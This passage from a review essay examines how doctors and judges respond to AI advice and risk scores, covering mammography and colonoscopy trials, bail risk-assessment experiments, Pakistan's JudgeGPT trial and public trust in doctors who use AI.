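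The order in which doctors see the case and the advice deserves more testing than it has had. None of the experiments described so far compared doctors who saw the advice at the start with doctors who saw it only after committing to an answer. Goddard's British general practitioners did answer first, and wrong advice still misled them, so answering first doesn't solve the problem, though it might reduce it. Sánchez recommends teaching doctors to list possible diagnoses before consulting a program, but says nobody has measured the effect.

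Workload can increase reliance because checking takes time. In Dratsch's experiment, the radiologists read faster over time, though this may have been practice. Software doesn't necessarily free up time for checking. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Cusacovich's doctors took 10.7% longer with the assistant. A hospital that buys such software to get through more patients may therefore leave its doctors too little time to use it well. These studies didn't vary time pressure, so they can't show how much it matters.

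### Advice in real clinics

Field studies show what happens when programs are wrong at their usual rate and patients' health is at stake, though they can't measure automation bias directly because they don't plant errors. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% fewer readings to do.

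The later results matter more for the worry about missed cancers. If radiologists had stopped looking carefully wherever the program found nothing, more women in the AI group should have developed a cancer between screenings. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups had the same rate of false alarms among healthy women. So Taib's result may be real for individual women and still be outweighed by the benefit for women in general. The trial doesn't show whether AI screening prevents deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

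Other programs have helped less in ordinary practice than in trials. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can draw a box around possible polyps on the screen. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In an Italian-led trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* found a much smaller difference across about 17,600 colonoscopies, 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and doctors found no more of the advanced adenomas that are most likely to become dangerous.

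Doctors may ignore some of the software's marks. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found that the software helped inexperienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps of at least 5 millimetres but made no difference to experienced ones. They mention that some doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing and its false marks tiring. Experienced doctors may also have had less to learn from it.

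*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing whether doctors adopt a machine's conclusions. It randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot based on a small OpenAI model. The chatbot asked about symptoms for three or four minutes, then wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. Consultations took 3.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used the chatbot.

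Tao and colleagues checked whether the specialists were copying the reports. They used a computer to predict from doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and its predictions were little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in how the notes recorded the patient's history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is the best evidence that doctors can read a machine's suggestion and still decide much as they would have without it.

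It isn't conclusive, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the specialist would have concluded anyway, which seems quite likely. The reports and the notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the others the doctor hadn't recorded one. If the chatbot was wrong about a few patients and their doctors followed it, the effect would be too small to show up across hundreds of notes. The specialists themselves thought the suggestions mattered, and 63 of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

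Doctors sometimes can't tell how good a program is, even after using it for years. Sánchez describes a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who gets one alert at a time can judge whether that patient looks septic, but she never sees a list of the patients the program missed, so even checking every alert carefully wouldn't show her how unreliable the absence of an alert is.

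### Loss of unaided skill

Doctors need the same skill to catch a program's mistakes as to work without it, and that skill can fade if they stop using it. The first direct evidence of this came from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Across 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez.

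If AI caused that drop, doctors' use of the software with some patients reduced adenoma detections by about a fifth among patients examined without it. But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have missed more because they were busier. Budzyń's team concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection without it (quoted by HMP Global Learning Network).

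Pedersen and colleagues designed their Norwegian study to test whether any change lasts. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

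Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors were significantly better or worse at finding polyps after using AI than before. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often at the end than at the start and three less often, as expected by chance. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the kinds of patients these doctors had seen. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

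The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A doctor used to seeing boxes on the screen may search less actively on days without them, and return to her old habits once the boxes are gone for good. This would do little to reassure patients, because hospitals that adopt such software rarely plan to remove it.

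The doctors in both studies learned their skills before the software arrived. A radiologist who has used a program since her first week of training may never learn to recognise a harmless artery as the experienced readers did. The woman who asks for an unaided reading because the program is unreliable for dense breasts needs a radiologist who can still read well without it.

### How far a doctor's judgement stays independent

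In the sense that matters to a patient, a doctor judges independently of a program if she would still avoid its mistakes after seeing its output. The studies by Taib and Cusacovich and the aneurysm study allow an estimate of this because they recorded how doctors did on the same kinds of cases without the program. The last column below gives the drop in success as a share of the doctors' unaided success.

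| Doctors and type of program error | Avoided the error without the program | Avoided it with the program | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-screening readers, missed cancers | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Inexperienced readers, false aneurysms | 63% | 23% | 63% |
| Moderately experienced readers, false aneurysms | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| Very experienced readers, false aneurysms | 63% | 63% | 0% |
| Family doctors, wrong diagnoses | 61% | 44% | 28% |

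The estimates are rough because they come from small groups, and the figure for family doctors could be due to chance. An inexperienced reader also counts as misled if she rated a healthy artery as slightly suspicious instead of unremarkable, even if she would have sent the patient home. But Goddard's general practitioners, who lost about a third of their right answers to wrong advice, fall within the same range. In most groups, doctors who would have avoided an error on their own usually still avoided it with the program, but a substantial minority did not.

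This makes premise 3 of the intermediary view partly true. Doctors keep their own judgement, and in Tao's trial it apparently changed little. But its strength varies with the doctor's experience and the type of mistake, and a patient can't see either. The woman with the mammogram can reasonably trust an experienced radiologist to dismiss a false alarm, but she has less reason to trust the same radiologist to find a cancer the program missed, even though finding cancers is what she most wants a radiologist to do.

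The woman needs a radiologist who departs from the program only when it is wrong, so more independence wouldn't always be better for her. The doctors in Goh's study may have kept their own opinions when better ones were available, and the radiologists in Dratsch's rejected many correct suggestions. Judging by MASAI, a radiologist who ignored the program altogether would probably find fewer cancers.

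Hospitals could measure how well their doctors respond to machine advice. Sánchez proposes recording how often doctors override a program and periodically testing how well they work without it. He warns that an override rate is hard to interpret alone, so a hospital would also have to check who turned out to be right. For mammograms, it could review the images of women who later developed cancer and check what the program had marked, what the radiologist had decided, and whether the radiologist had formed a view before or after seeing the marks.

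## How judges and officials respond to risk scores and AI assistants

Much of the evidence about doctors comes from invented patients and planted errors. The evidence about judges is better because researchers in a few American counties randomized whether judges saw a risk score in real cases. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use for bail decisions.

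In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe how the PSA works. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts from his criminal record, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. The designers gave each fact a fixed weight based on past cases, so court staff can calculate the result from online records. They get one score for the risk that he will miss a court date and another for the risk that he will commit a new crime, each from one to six, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The PSA reports these risks separately, whereas the burglary defendant received a single score.

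A second step, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. Each jurisdiction sets its own framework to reflect its resources and how much risk it will accept. The recommendation therefore combines the forecast in the scores with a view about how much risk justifies bail. The judge may accept, change or ignore the recommendation.

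### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first of these trials from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners, the judicial officers who hold a defendant's first hearing, could release him on a signature bond, a promise to return, or require cash bail, which he has to pay before he can leave jail. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes also heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

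Staff calculated the recommendation even when the commissioner didn't see it, so researchers can tell how often the commissioner's decision would have matched it anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases.

| What the PSA recommended | Commissioner required cash bail, PSA hidden | Commissioner required cash bail, PSA shown |
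|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |

Commissioners agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't. Showing it therefore changed the result in about one case in 18. Overall use of cash bail stayed at about 25% because some decisions became harsher and others more lenient. When the printout recommended cash bail, commissioners rejected the recommendation almost half the time.

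*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, reports that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time. That makes the PSA sound far more influential than it was, because in the figures above, commissioners who hadn't seen it also agreed with it 70% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether the commissioners' decisions improved. If a defendant stays in jail because he can't pay bail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. That number should be about the same with and without the PSA, because the cases were divided at random. If commissioners give signature bonds to 550 of these people without the PSA and 560 with it, then the PSA has prevented needless bail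 for ten people. Researchers can count the 550 and the 560 directly, so they can calculate the difference without knowing the 700.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the commissioners' errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that if the recommendations had taken effect automatically, more defendants would have faced cash bail they didn't need, especially those who weren't white. For violent crime, they estimated that the recommendations were wrong more often overall than the commissioners were.

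Whether the commissioners did better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, they clearly did better if needless bail is at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they did better even if needless bail is only about a third as bad as the crime. With less weight on needless bail, the results are inconclusive, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no weighting at which the PSA alone did better. They also gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the facts behind the PSA and asked it to decide each case. It too would have ordered more needless bail than the commissioners did. Newer models might do better, but they couldn't consider what the defence lawyer said unless someone included it.

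This undermines the displacement view, at least for the PSA. Hatherley argues that decision-makers ought to defer to a more accurate source. In Dane County, the PSA was no more accurate than the people who used it, so they had no such reason to defer to it.

The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole study period and two years of follow-up. About 28% of defendants committed new crimes when the commissioner had the PSA, and 27% when the commissioner did not. There was no real difference in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

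Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well. Released defendants with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail did little to change behaviour. The team estimates that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on one kind of bond but not on another. If that is right, commissioners would have done little to reduce crime or missed hearings through their choice of bond, even with a perfect score.

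### Stricter judges in Utah

A later trial tested the PSA under different conditions, in four Utah counties where judges make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. They see the charges, the arresting officer's statement and whatever criminal history they look up, but hear nothing from the defendant or any lawyer. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,855 cases from this trial to demonstrate a new statistical method.

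These judges didn't rely heavily on the PSA, even though they had so little other information. When it recommended release, they required cash bail about 80% of the time if they couldn't see the recommendation and 72% of the time if they could. The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' decisions in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. In both places, seeing the recommendation moved decisions about six percentage points towards it.

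| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the recommendation without seeing it | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreed with the recommendation after seeing it | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Share of disagreements that disappeared | 19% | 10% |

Showing Utah's judges the PSA made them more lenient, but whether it improved their decisions depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of values and found that the more harm they attributed to cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. A defendant's lawyer and a victim might therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results without either making a statistical mistake.

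The judges may have had some reason to be strict. Among defendants whose judge didn't see the PSA, 14.0% of those given cash bail against its recommendation were arrested for a new crime within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom the judge chose to release, as the PSA recommended. Perhaps the judges noticed something in the officer's statement that the PSA didn't include. But time in jail can also affect what people do afterwards, and six in seven of the defendants they treated more strictly were not arrested for a new crime in that period.

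### Which judges override, and for whom

An override may protect a defendant whose case is unusual or expose him to the judge's prejudices. Both seem to have happened in Virginia, which introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of research by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, judges often overrode the recommendations, and the tool's influence fell over time. We would expect its influence to grow if judges were becoming dependent on it.

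When judges overrode the tool, a defendant's age, marital status and job helped predict a more lenient sentence than it suggested, while being black predicted a longer one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. The pattern alone doesn't prove bias, since judges may have been reacting to facts the researchers couldn't see, but it is a reason not to treat every override as a sign of careful attention. Stevenson and Doleac tentatively estimate that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

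Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied the overrides of 62 judges and found that some judges did better than the algorithm, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. To learn why, the three researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm didn't use. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose alleged crimes had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. Both groups seem to have used extra information, but the better judges were better at choosing it.

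A judge who looks beyond the score may consider why the burglary defendant missed his hearing, but she may also hold his out-of-state address against him. He therefore has reason to care about how well a judge overrides the score, not just how often.

A study from RAND, an American research institute, seems to show that judges should override risk assessment tools less often. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) look at cases in which the tool recommended release. About 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often gave the defendant's criminal record and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. Those who followed it most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed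 it least, yet the defendants assigned to them reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed it more.

However, a judge who follows many recommendations to release people may simply be lenient. She might have released the same defendants without any tool, just as Dane County's commissioners mostly agreed with a recommendation they hadn't seen. Anwar and colleagues provide good evidence that strict judges could release more people without endangering the public. Their results are weaker evidence for the value of following a machine's advice, because the advice happened to be more lenient than the strict judges were. Dane County's commissioners would have ordered more needless bail if they had followed their tool's recommendations.

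Officials outside the courts may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and they tested for it in their studies of predictions about teachers. In one experiment, Dutch participants were more willing to act on an unfavorable prediction if it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. It made no difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, they didn't find this pattern. They suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

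Selective adherence would be hard to see in official statistics. An office might follow 70% of warnings about each ethnic group, which looks even-handed, but check the evidence carefully for one group and barely at all for another. If officials dismiss false warnings about the majority but accept them about a minority, the outcome is biased even when the tool errs equally often for both.

### What the averages may hide

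Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from studies like these that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They think this should ease fears that such tools cause automation bias in court. Their review is broad but not systematic, so they may have missed studies that point the other way, and nearly all the research is American.

The average effect of risk scores on judges' decisions is small, perhaps partly for practical reasons. In MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, most of the changes in release conditions came at a stage before the PSA report was ready, so judges had little chance to over-rely on the score. In the Dane County trial, the same commissioners handled cases with and without the PSA. If they learned from the printouts which facts to look for, they may have looked for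 those facts in the other cases too, and the trial would then understate the PSA's influence.

A small average effect can also include large effects on some people. Griffin and colleagues report that among defendants who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, 58% got a signature bond without the PSA and 45% got one with it. Most of the difference came from bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30% of these cases. So for about 13 in every 100 defendants with this score, the commissioner's knowledge of the PSA meant having to find money for bail instead of signing a promise. An early analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues also suggests that the PSA made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. These effects would partly cancel out in the average.

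We can't tell whether the commissioners deferred to the PSA in these cases. They may have weighed the score against everything else and found that it made the difference, as a defender of the intermediary view would expect. Or they may have seen a five and considered nothing else. Researchers could test this by looking at defendants whose high scores have an innocent explanation. If a five made commissioners equally harsh towards a man who missed court because he was in hospital and a man who just didn't turn up, they were probably deferring. The trial's published results rule out widespread deference, but they don't include this comparison, so they can't rule out deference in particular cases.

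Research on risk scores also provides little evidence about AI assistants that write. A judge can reject a score just by disagreeing with a number, but a draft ruling contains selected facts and reasons for a conclusion, so to reject it she may have to notice what is missing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi exclude drafting and research tools from their review, so their reassuring conclusions don't cover those tools.

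### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of an AI assistant for judges took place in Pakistan's trial courts, which have fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. Researchers built the assistant, a chatbot called JudgeGPT, for these courts using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Before it answers, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for relevant passages, which it cites so that the judge can check the answer.

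In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 volunteer judges from 118 district courts to three groups. Of these judges, 1,197 received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it, 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course used the tool much more, logging in about 56 times and sending 212 requests, compared with 10 logins and 25 requests for those who had JudgeGPT but took the general course.

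Courts also seem to have resolved more cases. Official records count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of their judges who had received both JudgeGPT and the specific course by spring 2024. The median district, where this share was about a fifth, resolved about 1,848 more cases in a year than the researchers would have expected without JudgeGPT, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

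The increase held up under the team's statistical checks, but it is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it and had ordinary caseloads, each must have resolved about 30% more cases, which is a lot for a tool they opened once or twice a week. The study also randomly assigned judges rather than districts, and a district's share of JudgeGPT users depended partly on how many of its judges had volunteered. The records so far cover only one year after the training began. JudgeGPT probably helped judges work faster, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

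Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that faster rulings were worse. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, though this result doesn't hold under the strictest statistical corrections. The team also had GPT compare rulings that the same judge had written before and after the training. GPT chose the later ruling in 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and the specific course, and in 42% for those without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample agreed with GPT about as often as they agreed with each other. But a clear, well-argued ruling can still reach the wrong result. The best evidence of such errors would be how often higher courts overturn these rulings, which may take years to emerge.

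The researchers could also see what judges asked JudgeGPT. Nearly 60% of requests were for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently decided the outcome and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges handed over what the researchers call substantive work, asking JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from them.

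The one-fifth figure is a share of requests, so the share of cases may differ, and judges may have rejected the answers. But the Pakistani logs record what judges typed, which makes them more informative than surveys such as the one in which few American federal judges said they used AI to inform decisions. They show that at least some judges will ask AI for the conclusion itself, even after hearing that they remain responsible for it.

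The trial can't show what happened when JudgeGPT was wrong, because the researchers didn't plant errors or check how often judges repeated the chatbot's mistakes. It therefore has no figures comparable to those for radiologists who followed bad suggestions. The researchers also didn't ask litigants whether they knew about JudgeGPT or trusted a judge who used it. The appeal rate is a poor substitute, since litigants may accept a ruling because they find it fair or because they can't afford to challenge it.

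### Unanswered debt claims in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles court that is testing a drafting tool has also helped researchers build an assistant for a narrower task. When someone sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. The others depend entirely on court staff to notice if the claim is too old, too large or unsupported by evidence.

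In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the court's research attorneys spend only four minutes on each case, although the average file has about 55 pages. The team checked 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. The court should have refused the judgment in 4% of them, awarded less in 10%, and required the plaintiff to correct the paperwork first in 32%.

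The assistant uses GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, to check each file against seven requirements, such as proof of when the debtor last made a payment. For each requirement, it gives a recommendation and quotes the passages that support it. Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant by training 66 law students and asking each to review 12 cases with or without it. Students who had the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time.

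The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were at least slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Some followed wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but only in a few cases for each requirement. The gains were largest where a reviewer had to search many pages for one fact. If the assistant gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment and quotes the page, a student can confirm it in seconds. A finding that evidence is missing is harder to check, because there is nothing to quote.

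In 18 of the reviews, the plaintiff had asked for more money than the original claim allowed. Unaided students caught this 11 times, and students with the assistant caught it 17 times. The debtor had never come to court, so if the reviewer missed the excess, probably nobody else would have objected.

The students had up to ten minutes for each case and a checklist, which real staff don't have. They were also less experienced than the staff, so the assistant could be more or less useful in practice. The task mostly involved checking facts against a list, and success at that doesn't show that a judge would read a draft ruling on a disputed question as critically. Like the Pakistani trial, this one didn't measure what the losing parties thought of the process. A debtor who never saw the file might trust the court more if he knew that someone had used software to check it properly, or less if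 he thought the software had decided the case.

### Why judges seem to override more than doctors

Judges rejected about a quarter of the PSA's recommendations in Dane County and more than half in Utah. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category only a fifth of the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures don't show whether judges are more independent than radiologists, because the bail trials counted all departures from the advice, good or bad, including many decisions that judges would have made anyway.

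A fairer comparison measures how often people changed their answer because of the machine. In most of the groups of doctors for whom we can estimate this, wrong advice from the program eliminated between 22% and 63% of the right answers they would have given alone. In the bail trials, seeing the advice eliminated 10% to 19% of judges' disagreements with it. Judges still appear more independent than doctors, but by less than the override rates suggest. The comparison is still rough because nobody knows in which bail cases the advice was wrong.

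The quality of the advice may explain part of the remaining difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six bail tools, including the PSA, which rates their accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common scale. A tool at 0.64 gives a defendant who missed court a higher score than one who didn't about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge who gives such a tool limited weight may be responding sensibly. The decline in Virginia fits this explanation, since judges who found that a tool added little would gradually stop using it.

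The PSA also gives judges little new information, since its nine facts are mostly in the defendant's record. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After leaving out a minority of cases that no simple rule could explain, they could predict at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates from a few questions about matters such as age and criminal record. But each magistrate had a different rule, and two magistrates with similar cases reached the same result only about 55% of the time. If judges in other counties are similar, a score mostly gives them another formula for facts they have already weighed in their own way. By contrast, a radiologist's program may find something in the image that she overlooked.

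This research also suggests that many bail decisions follow a rule even without a machine, which complicates the idea that a machine threatens judges' attention to the individual. But Manchanda and colleagues looked at the files for a sample of the decisions that no rule could explain. They found errors in the data, charges from other counties, and details of the case that the judge had mentioned but the database had left out, so judges do sometimes take a defendant's unusual circumstances into account.

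Judges and doctors also answer different kinds of question. If a program correctly detects cancer on a mammogram and the radiologist disagrees, she is wrong. A judge can accept that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and still think the risk doesn't justify bail. Some overrides are therefore disagreements about values, which better forecasts wouldn't resolve. This may explain why the same tool was too harsh for commissioners in one state and too lenient for judges in another, though each place also had its own framework for turning scores into recommendations.

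Professional norms are a less convincing explanation. Judges have a duty to decide independently, and some courts have told them not to rely on scores. But doctors have similar ideals, and in experiments many still follow bad advice. Norms also don't easily explain why some judges in RAND's study followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time and others more than 70%.

Judges may also override recommendations because they fear public blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may be named in the newspaper, but nobody will ever know if she jails someone who would have returned to court. This fear would lead judges to override mostly toward jail, as they did in Utah. But in Dane County, commissioners who saw the PSA rejected 162 recommendations for cash bail and only 70 for release. Fear of blame may influence some judges, but it can't be the main reason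 for overrides everywhere, and none of these studies measured it.

The evidence best fits two explanations, that the tools are weak and that the questions differ. If judges resist risk scores mainly because the scores add little, defendants can't count on judges to resist an AI assistant that has read the whole file and drafts a persuasive ruling.

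## What patients and the public trust when they learn a machine was consulted

Most evidence on affected people's trust comes from experiments in which members of the public imagine being a patient or read about a judge. Researchers vary whether the doctor or judge used a machine, and for what, and compare people's ratings. In the trials of AI assistants in Pakistan and Los Angeles, nobody asked litigants whether they trusted the court.

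### A doctor who advertises AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of simply mentioning AI. In January 2025 they showed 1,276 American adults invented advertisements for family doctors, like those on billboards or social media. One group's advertisements didn't mention AI. The other three groups read that the doctor used it for office work, diagnosis or choosing treatments.

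All three mentions of AI lowered the doctor's ratings. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 3.88 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.66 with AI for office work, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. Ratings of competence and empathy fell by similar amounts. Willingness to make an appointment fell most, from 3.61 to between 3.15 and 3.32. These effects are small. A randomly chosen person who read nothing about AI would rate the doctor as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen person who read about AI diagnosis roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the mention had made no difference.

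The displacement view does not easily explain the result for office work. A program that schedules appointments takes over none of the doctor's medical authority, yet it reduced trust in the doctor nearly as much as a program that diagnoses, and the differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. People may have reacted to the word "AI", or to the kind of doctor who would advertise it on a billboard. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may have feared that the doctor would rely too much on AI. They also suggest fears of less time with the doctor, higher costs or misuse of data, which do not concern who makes the decision.

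People seem to judge doctors they know differently from those they don't. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports on focus groups about heart care, in which participants generally said their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. Several based their trust on years of personal contact. Someone reading an advertisement has no such contact, and neither does the woman with the mammogram, who will never meet her radiologist.

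### What the machine does and when the doctor looks

Unlike the advertisements, two German experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues explained how the doctor used AI. Participants imagined four visits to an eye doctor who worked without AI, with a program that highlighted features in the images, or with one that also suggested a diagnosis.

In the first experiment, which 489 people completed in March and April 2025, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. The highlighting did not significantly change this trust, but the suggested diagnosis lowered it, and participants also rated the doctor as less trustworthy. In written comments, many worried that doctors would depend on the program, and one wrote that "people rely on AI very quickly". Some said they would prefer the doctor to reach a diagnosis before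 looking at the program's.

The team tested that suggestion in a second experiment with 570 people between June and October 2025. In half of the versions with AI, the doctor looked at the program's output only after making an independent assessment.

| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decisions | Belief that the doctor would neglect individual circumstances | Willingness to follow the advice |
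|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, seen with the images | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, seen after an own assessment | 5.54 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after an own assessment | 5.35 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis lowered trust only when the doctor saw it together with the images. When the doctor assessed the images before seeing the suggestion, trust was about as high as with highlighting and no lower than without AI. Highlighting raised trust above that in a doctor working alone, regardless of when the doctor saw it. The first experiment found no such increase, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it suggests that not every use of AI lowers trust.

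The order may have mattered because the imagined patient could observe it. In the sequential versions, the doctor told the patient the assessment before consulting the program. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A woman who only gets a letter can't see whether the radiologist formed a view before opening the program's output, so the finding may not apply to her.

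The order also affects how people assign blame. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a mock malpractice study in which laypeople judged a doctor who had disagreed with correct AI advice. They judged the doctor more harshly for reading the scan once, with the advice available, than for reading it first without AI and then again with it. Perhaps they took the separate first reading as a sign of care, even though the doctor reached the same wrong conclusion.

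### The fear of being treated like everyone else

Some of the distrust may come from what psychologists call uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's own case. Longoni and colleagues proposed it as a reason people prefer human doctors to AI. In the German experiments, participants were asked how much they agreed that, for example, the doctor "would not take my unique circumstances into account". They agreed most when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis together with the images. People expected less individual attention from a human doctor because of what a program had shown her.

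Even the highest average, 3.46, was below the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so most participants were not very worried. In the first experiment, the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had misremembered how the doctor used AI, but in the second it remained significant.

People have the same worry about judges who use AI. In an American experiment on bail and sentencing, one participant objected that AI "does not allow for decisions based on mitigating or aggravating circumstances". If a defendant missed a hearing because he was in hospital, the worry is justified only if the AI's score makes the judge less likely to listen to his explanation.

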